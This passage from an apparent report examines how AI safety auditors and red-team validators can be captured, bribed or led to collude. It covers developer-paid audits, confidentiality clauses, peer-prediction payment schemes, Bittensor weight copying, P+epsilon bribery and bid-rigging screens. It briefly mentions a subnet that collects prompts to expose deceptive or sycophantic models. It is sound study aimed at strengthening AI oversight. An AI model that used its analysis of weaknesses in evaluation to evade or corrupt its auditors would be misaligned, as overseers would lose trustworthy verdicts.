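They argue that each part depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Plants could also still offer side payments to auditors who earned a higher fee if nobody checked the readings.

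An AI audit would be harder to back-check. The engineering colleges could repeat a standard measurement, but much of an AI audit involves judging evidence that only the developer holds. A second team would need the same access, and the developer may have changed the model by then.

### Should developers pay their auditors?

The six companies that have promised the White House to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 will be in much the same position as the plants under Gujarat's old system. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) objects that auditors are paid by the companies they grade. METR is an exception, since it accepts free tokens from developers but not money.

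One argument for making developers pay is the polluter-pays principle. Developers create the risk and profit from it, so they should pay for checking it, rather than leaving taxpayers or charities to do so. Developers also control the models, documents and computing power that an auditor needs. Few independent evaluators could afford the tokens for many inquiries like the one into the Hugging Face break-in.

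Supporters also point to financial audits, which companies have long paid for themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the assurance profession has spent decades developing standards of competence and independence, and that AI audits need similar standards. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and so would probably gain from rules that require accreditation.

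The same article's criticism of the White House accord doesn't depend on that interest. According to Desai, the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could agree on a narrow scope with a firm that had helped design its controls and then publish a favourable report.

Financial markets are a weaker precedent for developer-paid AI audits than they first appear. Duflo and colleagues name financial auditing and credit ratings among the markets with the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's. They cite a comparison of ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Since 2002, auditors of public companies in the United States have also answered to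 an oversight body that decides who may do the work, investigates them and sets fines. A developer that pays its AI auditor uses the same payment arrangement without that oversight.

Critics say money is only part of the problem. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that has called for developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the forum's members share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. The chief executive of one member, for instance, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

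A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticises the forum's written standard for independence. Bak-Coleman says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and can't stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators. In an invented example, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times the salary during the evaluation. This is essentially the same problem as Tirole's defence contractor, and a ban on fees would not prevent it.

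*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also think existing evaluators are too close to the leading developers. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at leading developers are well placed to judge their models. Both sides have a point, because people with the experience to be good auditors often have friends at the company and may return to work there.

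Gujarat's new system separated who pays auditors from who chooses them, though much of the dispute treats the two as one question. AI developers could pay a levy into a central fund, and a regulator could assign auditors at a fixed fee. Developers would still pay for the audits but could not reward a lenient auditor with another contract. The Gujarat experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money themselves, but the auditors' incentives should be similar.

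The harder problem is finding enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models. If a regulator picks at random from only three auditors, each will soon be assigned to the same developer again and may still want its goodwill. Random assignment would probably work better for routine audits of ordinary AI products, which many more firms can do.

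### Confidentiality terms

A developer may not need to bribe an auditor if it can use the contract to stop the auditor from disclosing findings. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because an auditor may see trade secrets or a working attack that has no fix yet. The danger is a clause that lets the developer decide whether unfavourable conclusions appear in the report.

Such a clause makes silence cheaper to buy because the payment no longer has to be hidden, so λ rises towards 1. If the auditor would also owe a penalty *P* for breaking the contract, the reward for reporting must be at least λ*B* + *P*. With λ = 1 and a penalty of $200,000, the minimum reward in the earlier example rises from $500,000 to $1.2 million.

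There is good evidence, however, that an evaluator can criticise a developer that gives it access to confidential material. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on material that Anthropic had not made public, and still concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This is only one case, though, and outsiders can't count the criticisms that evaluators leave out.

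Two of Anthropic's 2026 terms for evaluators also help. METR publishes its results, which makes it harder to suppress a whole assessment, and Anthropic asks evaluators to hold no equity, which removes one reason to be lenient with the company. Neither term addresses later job offers or the wish for continued access.

A contract could protect secrets without giving the developer control of the verdict. The developer could remove specific technical details, while the auditor kept the right to publish the conclusion and to state whether the removed details affected it. The contract could also set a date when confidentiality about a fault ends, so that the developer would have time to repair the fault but could not block publication.

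## Validators who copy or coordinate their verdicts

A validator's verdict decides whether a red-teamer earns anything, but few organisers can check every verdict, because that would mean repeating the validators' work. Hiring people to grade the verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because the graders also need a reason to be careful and honest, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser point out in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004). Some organisers therefore pay validators for agreeing with each other, but validators can also agree without reading the submissions.

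Most of the evidence on validators copying or coordinating their verdicts is mathematical or comes from Bittensor, the cryptocurrency network that hosts RedNet. There seem to be no documented cases of validators forming a ring in AI evaluation.

### A game with three validators

Suppose three validators judge each finding separately. For each validator, the organiser picks one of the other two at random and pays the validator $10 if the two verdicts match. Half of all findings are valid. A proper check takes $2 worth of effort and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and validators make their mistakes independently.

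If all three check, any two of them agree 82% of the time, because they are either both right or both wrong. Each earns $8.20 on average, or $6.20 after the cost of effort. A validator who says "valid" without reading, while the other two check, matches them half the time and earns $5. Honest judging is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. But so is always saying "valid":

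| What the other two do | You check and report honestly | You say "valid" unread |
|---|---|---|
| Both check | $6.20 | $5.00 |
| Both always say "valid" | $3.00 | $10.00 |

Validators each earn $3.80 more per finding when they all always say "valid" than when they all judge honestly. Of this, $2 is saved effort and $1.80 comes from avoiding the disagreements that arise under honest judging. If checking were free and always accurate, the two equilibria would pay the same.

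If two of the three validators agree to always say "valid" while the third checks, the two earn $7.50 each and the third earns only $3, so the third would earn more by joining them.

Validators can also stop judging honestly without colluding. If 80% of findings are invalid, a validator who always says "invalid" matches honest colleagues 74% of the time and earns $7.40, more than the $6.20 from judging honestly. This is a realistic worry, since Google found that the vast majority of automated reports to its open-source bounty were invalid.

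### Paying for prediction

*Peer prediction* pays people according to how well their report predicts someone else's. Miller and colleagues give the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who dislikes the product should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it, so paying buyers for agreeing with each other would encourage this buyer to lie.

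Under peer prediction, the organiser uses each report to calculate the chance that the next buyer will like the product, which is 71% after a favourable report and 54% after an unfavourable one. The first buyer's score is the logarithm of the calculated probability of the next buyer's actual report. A first buyer who disliked the product then scores −0.69 on average by telling the truth and −0.75 by lying. The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive and scale them up to compensate buyers for their effort.

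The method assumes that the organiser knows how common good products are and how reliable buyers' impressions are, and that buyers share these beliefs. Honesty is also the best strategy only if the other buyers are honest. If everyone always says "good", each buyer scores −0.34 every time, which is higher than the −0.63 they would average if everyone were honest.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude. They suggest choosing whose report to compare only after all the reports are in. If a statistical analysis finds suspicious patterns, the organiser could hire an outside expert to evaluate the product independently. The organiser can also make the payments add up to zero, so that raters can't all earn more by colluding, but they could still all collude to avoid the effort of judging.

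*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes paying validators only for agreement above the chance rate. Each validator judges several findings, and the organiser uses their verdicts on other findings to estimate how often two validators would agree by chance. Two validators who always say "valid" agree every time, but their chance rate is also 100%, so they earn nothing. In the three-validator example, honest validators agree 82% of the time and the chance rate is 50%. Each would earn 32% of $10, which is $3.20, or $1.20 after subtracting the cost of effort.

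Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest effort is the equilibrium that pays every validator the most. But their proof assumes that a validator who makes no effort can only guess. It also assumes that validators can't collude because they don't know who else is judging the same finding.

A ring can get around this by agreeing on a rule that approves some findings and rejects others, such as approving only reports with an even number of words. Its members always agree, when chance alone would produce agreement only about 50% of the time, so each earns $5 for almost no effort. A corrupt ring could instead approve its friends' findings and reject everyone else's. If friends submit half the findings, the organiser also pays each validator $5 for these biased verdicts.

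In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) try to design payment schemes that resist coalitions. In their example, customers rate a plumber, and a simple scheme pays a customer $1.54 if their "good" report matches another customer's and $2.62 if their "bad" report does. Honest customers average about $1.40, but they could each earn $2.62 if they all reported "bad".

An alternative payment rule needs at least four raters and pays a rater well when all but one of the others agree with that rater. Unanimous reports earn nothing, while a lone dissenter earns a tiny amount, so it is no longer an equilibrium for all raters to give the same report every time.

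This version assumes that colluders all follow the same rule and don't make side payments. A ring that gives its members different roles can still earn more than honest raters would. With four raters and the plumber example's figures, honest customers earn about $1.82 each on average. If three customers say "bad" and one says "good", the three earn about $12.36 each and the fourth almost nothing, for an average of $9.27. They can share the money or take turns saying "good".

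Jurca and Faltings also consider rings that include only some of the raters, which are easier to resist. But they conclude that no payment rule can stop a coalition of all the raters if its members can pay one another, because the members will submit whichever reports earn the most. One person who controls all the accounts can do the same without side payments.

### Checking some verdicts

Word count is only one of the clues that raters can report instead of judging quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies payment schemes that use only the raters' own reports and work without advance knowledge of how those reports will be distributed. It proves that for every such scheme, there are situations in which all raters would do better by reporting an easily observed clue than by doing the work. The organiser can't tell from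 the reports alone whether raters are judging quality or something irrelevant.

Validators may be able to coordinate without talking to one another, for example by basing their verdicts on a report's length or claimed severity. Gao and colleagues cite several peer prediction experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

The organiser can avoid this problem by having a trusted evaluator rejudge a random sample of the findings. Validators earn a bonus if their verdict matches the trusted one and a flat fee for every unchecked verdict. Suppose the bonus is $100 and the evaluator is always right. A careful validator wins the bonus in 90% of checks and a lazy one in 50%, so careful work earns an average of $40 more per check. If the evaluator checks at least 5% of verdicts, careful work earns at least $2 more per verdict on average, which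 covers the $2 of effort.

Gao and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of peer-prediction schemes, paying for agreement on unchecked verdicts never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the most rewarding equilibrium. In this example, continuing to pay $10 for agreement raises that number. The evaluator would have to check 9% of verdicts before honest judging paid more than everyone saying "valid", and 16% before a validator had reason to start checking while the others did not.

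The table compares average pay per verdict after effort. The last row leaves out the flat fee, which is the same in every column.

| Payment rule | Everyone checks | Everyone says "valid" | Everyone uses an irrelevant clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for agreement | $6.20 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $10 × agreement above chance | $1.20 | $0 | $5.00 |
| 10% chance of a check with a $100 bonus | $7.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

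Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checks very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate effort. The disagreement depends partly on what rewards cost. Gao and colleagues assume that rewards are free to the organiser, as grades or points would be. They report that a similar system worked over three years in a large class whose students graded one another. An organiser who pays money would spend $9 per verdict on bonuses under the last rule, plus the flat fees and the evaluator's time. Simple agreement pay would cost $8.20.

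Checks that are frequent enough to prevent laziness may still be too rare to prevent bribery. In the earlier example, a validator could earn $180 by calling a reworded finding new and splitting the $360 reward with the tester. If the evaluator checks 5% of verdicts, the penalty for a failed check would have to be at least $3,600 to deter this. Test cases with known answers could replace some of the evaluator's checks, but the penalties would have to be just as large.

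### Copying on Bittensor

Bittensor consists of separate markets called *subnets*, where validators score other participants' work and earn cryptocurrency. One subnet, Trishool, collects prompts meant to expose deception, flattery and other bad behaviour in language models. Its validators run the prompts through the auditing tool Petri, according to TrishoolAI's *Trishool Subnet*.

For each participant, the network calculates a *stake-weighted median* of the validators' scores. A validator's *stake* is the amount of currency backing them. If validators with 20%, 35% and 45% of the stake give scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the median is 0.4, because adding up the stake from the highest score down gives 20% at 0.6 and 55%, more than half, at 0.4. Validators earn more for the same stake when their scores are closer to the medians.

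A validator who can see the others' scores can skip the work and submit the medians. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that this earned copiers more than any single honest validator, since honest validators sometimes disagree with the median. A copier needs no help from anyone, so copying alone isn't collusion as defined earlier. But the organiser still loses independent verdicts, and if most validators copy, a few honest ones decide the results.

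Bittensor's solution is *commit-reveal*. Validators submit encrypted scores that nobody can read until a set time has passed, so copiers have only old scores to copy. Opentensor's working paper *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) tested the idea by simulating a copier with 5% of the stake in each of 30 subnets, using just under two days of records.

On 20 subnets, a long enough delay reduced the copier's return below that of the median validator. The delay needed ranged from about one hour to 23 hours. On the other ten, none of the delays tested was long enough. Even on the 20 subnets where a delay worked, the copier earned more by copying than by handing its stake to an honest validator and paying the usual 18% commission.

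Hiding scores deters copying only if the correct scores change in the meantime. According to Bittensor's guide, if they barely change, old scores remain accurate enough for copying to be profitable. Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) simulated an additional penalty for copiers. When one participant's true score rose by 0.5, the penalty cut the copier's share of the payout from 0.71% to 0.53%. When the score rose by 0.1, the penalty cut the copier's share by only 6%, and from the eighth round onwards it helped the copier.

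### Do the answers about AI flaws change?

The correct verdict on a known flaw usually changes slowly. A jailbreak that works on Monday will probably work on Tuesday unless the developer updates the model, so a validator who has to score it again can repeat Monday's verdict without retesting. An announced fix is a reason to check again, but a lazy validator could assume the fix worked.

An organiser can avoid this problem by asking for verdicts on each finding only once. Validators have nothing to copy until the first verdicts become public, so the organiser only has to hide the verdicts until every validator has submitted one. Commit-reveal should therefore work well for new findings, even though the flaws themselves change slowly. It works badly for repeated tests of old flaws and for continually updated scores of each tester's skill. It also can't stop a validator from looking up a jailbreak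 that is already public.

Trishool's validators send their test results to a central platform, then fetch the final scores from it and post them to the network, so matching scores are no evidence that the validators judged independently. The platform may have a better check than agreement, because one of the five models in each test is misaligned and a prompt scores a point only if it leads to that model being identified.

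Another option is to change the questions often. Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes a Bittensor subnet for AI shopping agents that runs daily contests on new, hidden problems. The designers assumed that validators might collude with competitors, so they expected no secret to last. Safety testers could change the model or the target behaviour each day, but someone would have to prepare the new tests.

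Hiding scores doesn't stop a ring, because its members can privately tell one another what they plan to submit. If a ring holds more than half of a subnet's stake, it can also set the median, and honest validators then lose income for disagreeing with it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) found that in over half of the 64 subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets held a majority of the stake. Its data end in February 2025, just before a major change to the network, so current figures may differ.

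### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Paying validators for agreement also makes them unusually cheap to bribe. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe credited to Andrew Miller. Suppose 100 validators vote on a fake finding, and each earns $10 (*P*) for voting with the majority. A briber promises $10.01 (*P* + epsilon) to everyone who votes "valid", but only if the majority votes "invalid".

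| What most others vote | You vote "invalid" | You vote "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| "Invalid" | $10.00 | $10.01 |
| "Valid" | $0 | $10.00 |

Voting "valid" pays more whatever the others do. If all validators follow their own interest, "valid" wins and the briber owes nothing. The briber can lose at most about $490, if 49 validators take the offer and the other 51 don't. Validators have to believe the promise, so the briber might put the money in a smart contract that pays out automatically. A developer could use the same offer to get a real fault voted "invalid", without paying for silence as in the earlier auditor example.

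One defence is to require a deposit from each validator. Under a proposal that Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, validators in the minority lose more of their deposits the closer the vote is, and nearly all of them in an almost even split. With deposits of $500, the briber would have to promise each validator more than $510. That promise would cost about $25,000 if the bribe narrowly failed, but still nothing if it succeeded. Honest validators could also lose $500 over a difficult case.

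The organiser could also let a later vote decide who deserved payment in an earlier one, so that the briber has to win the later votes too. Buterin objects that if validators expect the briber to win some distant vote by actually paying, they have a reason to cooperate with the briber in every earlier vote. Kleros, which pays jurors to settle disputes, bases their pay on the outcome after any appeals. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* mentions cases in which this kind of bribe was offered.

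Validators might try to exploit the bribe by splitting their votes. If 51 of 100 vote truthfully and the other 49 take the bribe, the group collects both the organiser's rewards and the briber's money. But the plan is unstable because each truthful voter would expect to earn slightly more by switching sides.

*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how a system called UMA defends against bribery by paying voters in a token that would presumably lose value if people learned that the votes were corrupt. The post also suggests that the basic voting game may be somewhat resistant to bribes without any changes. Buterin likewise allows that such systems may survive in practice because enough people are honest.

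The free bribe works only if validators are paid for siding with the majority. Under the rule with a 10% chance of a check and a $100 bonus, a validator who has examined the fake finding loses $8 on average by voting "valid", however the others vote. The briber would have to pay each of 51 validators at least $8, or about $410 in total, even if the bribe succeeded. That is still cheap if the finding is worth $20,000 to the briber. The organiser should therefore have the trusted evaluator judge every finding that carries a large reward, and let that verdict override the vote.

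## Cartel screens that use bids

Economists have designed many screens to detect collusion among contractors, and most analyse sealed bids. The evidence for these screens comes from procurement, mostly for road contracts, and nobody appears to have tried them on AI audits.

### What rigged bids look like

Suppose four firms bid for each of two road contracts:

| | First tender | Second tender |
|---|---|---|
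| Bids | 100, 108, 117, 125 | 100, 103, 104, 105 |
| Mean | 112.5 | 103 |
| Standard deviation | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 8 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the losing bids | 8.5 | 1 |
| Relative distance | 0.94 | 3 |

The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of the bids (how widely they are spread) divided by their mean. The *relative distance* is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids.

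The first tender looks competitive because its prices are well spread out. In the second, the three losing bids are close together and the winning bid is set apart from them, as is often the case with cover bids. Firms that have agreed to lose can take the winner's price and add a few per cent so that none of them wins by accident. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) describes a ring in the Swiss region of See-Gaster whose members generally kept their cover bids at least 2–3% above the chosen winner's bid.

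An earlier Swiss method flags a tender if the coefficient of variation is below 6% and the relative distance is above 1. It would flag the second tender but not the first.

Another screen checks whether close bids are missing. For every bid in a large set of tenders, the investigator subtracts the lowest rival bid. The difference is slightly negative for a firm that only just won and slightly positive for one that only just lost. Competing firms should produce plenty of both. If hardly any differences are close to zero, winners could have charged a little more without losing contracts, and a firm competing for profit would have done so. A ring can leave a gap between the winning bid and the others without losing money, because its members fix the winning price first and place the cover bids above it.

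Chassang, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner found gaps around winning bids in Japanese procurement data. Imhof and Wallimann (2021) summarise the result in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* as showing that winning bids tend to be isolated when bidders collude. The screen needs many tenders because any single winner may have misjudged its rivals.

### Comparing bids with costs

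A contractor who is far from the site or busy with other jobs should bid more than a nearby contractor with idle crews. Cover bids need not follow costs, so in a 1993 study of American highway contracts, Porter and Zona compared the losing bids of suspected ring members with those of other firms. Costs helped explain the ranking of the other firms' bids, but not the ranking of the suspected members' bids.

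Bajari and Ye proposed two related tests in 2003. Both start with a formula that predicts a firm's bid from its own costs and its rivals' costs. Investigators rarely know these costs, so they instead use each firm's distance from the site and the value of the work it already has under contract.

The *independence* test checks whether the formula's errors for different firms move together. Suppose two firms both bid 8% more than predicted for one road and 5% less than predicted for the next. If this pattern continues, the firms may be sharing prices, but they may also have noticed the same steep slopes or soft ground, which the formula leaves out.

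The *exchangeability* test checks whether firms respond to costs in the same way. If two competing firms swapped costs, they should also swap bids. If an extra ten kilometres of travel raises one firm's bids by 1% and has no effect on another's, the second firm may be basing its prices on something other than its costs, or it may have better lorries, so that distance adds less to its costs.

Huber and Imhof (2021) point out in *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* that competition authorities usually lack data on firms' costs, especially before opening an investigation. The variation, distance and missing-bid screens need only the bids.

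### The Ticino road cartel

From January 1999 to March 2005, the road builders of the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged practically every contract there. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) reconstructs how they did it. The 17 firms had a written agreement with 13 articles and met every week. They had to declare all public tenders, and all private contracts above 20,000 Swiss francs, and then decided who would win each one.

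The agreement favoured firms that were near the site and had little other work. Each firm calculated a bid before the meeting, and any firm whose bid was too low raised it to protect the chosen winner. The firms had to be able to justify their cover bids from the tender documents. They made no side payments, but a firm that broke the agreement could lose its supply of asphalt, which members of the ring controlled.

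The ring raised prices by an estimated 45% or more. It escaped punishment because it broke up just before new fines took effect in April 2005.

Imhof, Madies and Huber ran Bajari and Ye's tests on bids from 183 rigged tenders and 40 later, competitive ones. All 103 pairs of bidders they tested from the cartel years were colluding:

| Test | Colluding pairs flagged | Colluding pairs missed | Pairs flagged after the cartel ended |
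|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 17 of 103 (17%) | 83% | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| Exchangeability | 34 of 103 (33%) | 67% | 14 of 26 (54%) |

Only four pairs failed both tests. These counts imply that 56 pairs, or 54%, passed both. The paper gives 43, but this figure seems to be swapped with the number of pairs that failed exactly one test.

The exchangeability test flagged a larger share of competing pairs than of colluding ones. The competitive sample is small, so this may be partly chance, but an investigator could not have relied on the test to tell the collusive period from the competitive one.

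The tests failed because the ring's bids rose with its members' costs. A firm roughly 2.7 times as far from the site had about 62% lower odds of being the lowest bidder. More distant firms also tended to submit higher losing bids, so comparing losing bids with costs, as Porter and Zona did, would probably have missed this ring too. The members may not have been trying to avoid detection, since giving each job to the firm with the lowest cost also left the most profit for the ring.

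The simpler screens work much better here because the ring put its bids in a believable order but left them too close together. According to Wallimann and colleagues, the coefficient of variation averaged 3.3% during the cartel and 9.5% afterwards. It was below 3.9% in three quarters of the rigged tenders and above 5.6% in three quarters of the later ones.

Comparing bids with an engineer's estimate would have been less useful. During the cartel, the winning bids were near or above the official estimates. After it ended, the lowest bids were about 30 percentage points below the estimates. The engineers had apparently come to treat the ring's prices as normal, and a buyer who has never seen a competitive market could do the same.

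### When honest firms also bid

One honest firm outside the cartel can hide the pattern. If such a firm bids 115 in the second tender, the coefficient of variation rises from 0.021 to 0.054, still below the 0.06 cut-off. But the relative distance falls from 3 to 0.54, so the Swiss method no longer flags the tender.

Wallimann and colleagues tested this by adding simulated honest bids from outsiders to the Ticino tenders. The two cut-offs classified 85% of tenders correctly with no outsiders and 67% with one. With three, they did no better than chance and caught only about 15% of the rigged tenders.

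They calculate the screens for every group of three or four bids in a tender. In the example with five bids, one group of four is still 100, 103, 104 and 105, so the suspicious pattern reappears. They then train a model on known cases to identify which combinations of results suggest a ring.

Another test used real tenders from the Swiss regions of See-Gaster and Graubünden, in which ring members bid against outsiders. Depending on the sample, the new method classified 67–84% of tenders correctly, compared with 61–77% for screens calculated only for whole tenders. The two fixed cut-offs caught only 8–14% of the rigged tenders.

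Even so, those cut-offs had already helped to expose the See-Gaster ring. The Swiss Competition Commission opened an investigation in 2013, mainly because of a statistical analysis of the canton's tenders from 2004 to 2010, and in 2016 it fined eight firms a total of more than 5 million francs. The analysis had pointed to six of them but missed one that never bid for the canton's contracts and another that was too small to stand out.

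The commission proved that the ring had tried to rig at least 200 contracts. A screen that misses most rigged tenders can still expose a ring that large, because investigators can check whether the same firms keep appearing in the tenders it flags. A ring that rigs only three contracts leaves much less of this evidence.

### Machine learning on bids

Machine-learning methods need examples of rigged and competitive tenders to learn from. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, used 584 tenders from four Swiss cartels, about half of them rigged. They trained two methods on part of the data and tested them on the rest. One was *lasso*, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful predictors, and the other averaged the predictions of several algorithms. The best predictors were the coefficient of variation and a version of the distance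 screen.

*Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) uses a network that links tenders that have similar sets of bidders. If firms A, B, C and D bid for one contract and A, B, C and E for another, the tenders share three of five firms, which gives a similarity of 0.6. The network gives more weight to links between tenders that are close in time. A suspicious pattern in one tender raises suspicion about the tenders linked to it.

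The test of this method was harder because the researchers trained it on all but one market and tested it on the one left out. The network's error rates below are calculated from the pooled tenders of all the markets, while the share correct is an average across markets.

| Method and data | Correct | Rigged tenders missed | Competitive tenders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Imhof, lasso, four Swiss cartels | 84% | 14% | 18% |
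| Huber and Imhof, average of algorithms, same data | 84% | 17% | 15% |
| Imhof, Viklund and Huber, eight Swiss and Japanese markets | 91% | 8% | 9% |
| Imhof, Viklund and Huber, eleven markets in five countries | 84% | 15% | 16% |

The 91% accuracy is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried 34 combinations of settings, with average accuracies from 79% to 91%, and reported the best one's accuracy on the same markets they used to choose it. The network still clearly outperforms older methods, which averaged 76% on those eight markets.

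Results varied widely between markets. In Brazil, where the data covered only 100 tenders for oil projects, the network missed half of the rigged ones. In Finland, it flagged 98 of 310 competitive tenders as rigged. It did poorly on school milk contracts in Ohio, where more than three quarters of the tenders had only three bids and ring members sometimes chose not to bid. The method can't use a tender with fewer than three bids. But in California, where nobody has uncovered a road-building cartel, it classed at least 94% of 1,245 tenders as competitive.

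Investigators can also screen groups of firms instead of single tenders. Imhof and Wallimann calculated the screens for groups of three firms that had bid together at least three times, using only those firms' bids. They classified about 90% of groups correctly in Switzerland, Japan and Italy. Normal variation differed between countries, so they suggest looking for a large fall in variation, such as a halving, instead of applying one cut-off everywhere.

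Detection methods are usually less accurate outside the country whose data they were trained on. The method in *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* classified pictures of firms' bids with about 90% accuracy when it was trained and tested in the same country. Its accuracy fell to 85–86% when it was trained on Japanese data and tested on Swiss data, and to 79% when it was trained on Swiss data and tested on Japanese data.

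Imhof co-wrote all of these Swiss and Japanese studies and has worked for the Swiss Competition Commission, so results from another group are useful. *Public procurement cartels* (2026) covers 73 cartels in seven European countries, using the kind of public data that authorities usually have. Its method was right 70–84% of the time across different countries and types of cartel, but 97% of the time when the researchers trained and tested it on a single cartel. The lower range is a better guide for an organiser in a new market.

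A ring that knows about the screens can also change its bids. The ring members in the second tender could have submitted cover bids of 108, 117 and 125, as in the competitive example. The winner would still have received 100, so the change would have cost them nothing. Faking a competitive pattern across hundreds of tenders and several screens at once would be harder, but software could do much of that work.

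### The Big Four case in Italy

The nearest precedent for collusion among AI auditors comes from a 2015 Italian tender for audit support. Consip, the state's central purchasing company, wanted firms to help public bodies monitor and audit programmes part-funded by the European Union. It divided the work, worth about €66.5 million, into nine lots.

Nine bidders took part, including the networks of Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest accounting groups. In October 2020, Italy's highest administrative court described the four networks' bids in a ruling on Deloitte & Touche, one of the companies involved (Consiglio di Stato, 2020). Each network offered discounts of 30–32% on the lots it wanted, and no two networks offered discounts that large on the same lot. On other lots, each network offered about 10–15% or did not bid.

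Consip noticed anomalies in the results and reported them, according to the decision by the Italian competition authority (AGCM) that opened the case in 2016. *The Italian Competition Authority targets an alleged bid rigging conspiracy* (2016) adds that only the four bidders offered different prices for different lots.

The small discounts in the cover bids made the tender look competitive and also reduced the advantage an outsider could gain from a very low price. Price counted for 30 of 100 points, and the scoring formula depended partly on the average discount, which the cover bids pulled down.

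The standard Swiss screen might have missed this pattern. If a lot has a starting price of 100 and the four networks offer discounts of 31%, 13%, 12% and 10%, their bids are 69, 87, 88 and 90. The relative distance is 11.8, which is extremely suspicious, but the coefficient of variation is 11.7%, which passes that check because it is well above the 6% cut-off. The screen flags a tender only if it fails both checks, so it would not flag this one.

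Comparing bids across lots is more informative. If four firms each chose two of the nine lots at random for their large discounts, the chance of no overlap would be about 1.4%. But firms don't choose at random. One may have an office in a particular region, and Deloitte & Touche argued that its choices made economic sense. The court, however, noted that the work was much the same in every lot, and that the company had bid aggressively for lot 4 but offered only a small discount on lot 9, which was worth much more.

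The authority also had documents. In October 2014, before the tender opened, partners in the four networks arranged to meet about it. Investigators found a file at EY, written before the bids were due, that divided the lots by "competence" and "interest". The court did not think EY could have known which lots its rivals wanted without talking to them. The four networks won only five of the nine lots, and in a later email PwC partners complained that Lattanzio, an outside bidder, had upset the balance.

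The Italian Competition Authority imposed fines of more than €23 million in 2017 (*Consip call for tender*, 2017). The Accountant reports fines of €8.6 million for EY, €7.7 million for KPMG, €5.9 million for Deloitte and €1.5 million for PwC.

Deloitte & Touche appealed. A lower court upheld the finding of collusion in 2018 but ordered the authority to recalculate the fine, partly because the court did not consider the agreement secret. The Consiglio di Stato rejected the company's appeal and restored the authority's original decision in full.

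The court accepted that parallel bids prove collusion only if no other explanation is plausible. But once the authority had produced the emails, the firms had to offer a lawful explanation for their conduct. The court also gave weight to a later Consip tender, in which the same networks offered much larger discounts that did overlap.

### Do AI audits produce bids worth screening?

These screens work only if firms submit sealed bids on many comparable contracts and the buyer records the losing bids.

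| Market | Sealed bids | Losing bids recorded | Comparable contracts | Number of tenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss road building | Yes | Yes, in official records | Mostly | Hundreds |
| Italian audit support | Yes | Yes | Yes | One, with nine lots |
| Tendered AI audits | Yes | If the buyer keeps them | Often not | Few so far |
| Bounties with posted prices | No | No | Not applicable | None |

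A developer that invites several auditors to quote for the same job meets the first condition and can easily meet the second. It should keep every quote, with the date and the scope of work, so that it can screen the bids later.

The contracts may not be comparable, since one audit might test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while another examines how the developer monitors its own agents. Comparing bids within each tender avoids part of this problem, but only if the auditors are quoting for the same work. If the brief is vague, three honest firms might quote $200,000, $500,000 and $900,000 because each plans a different audit. Nobody yet knows how much bids for these contracts normally vary, so a buyer has no sensible cut-off for treating bids as suspicious.

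The shortage of tenders is harder to fix. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. If each held one audit tender a year and they pooled the results, they would need about 30 years to match the 183 tenders from the Ticino cartel. Many tenders might also attract fewer than three quotes, because so few organisations can audit the most advanced models.

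Price may not decide who wins an evaluation contract. It was the main criterion for the Swiss road contracts, but a developer might reasonably pay twice as much for an auditor with better staff. A large gap between the two lowest quotes is then weak evidence of collusion, because the cheapest firm may not have expected to win on price.

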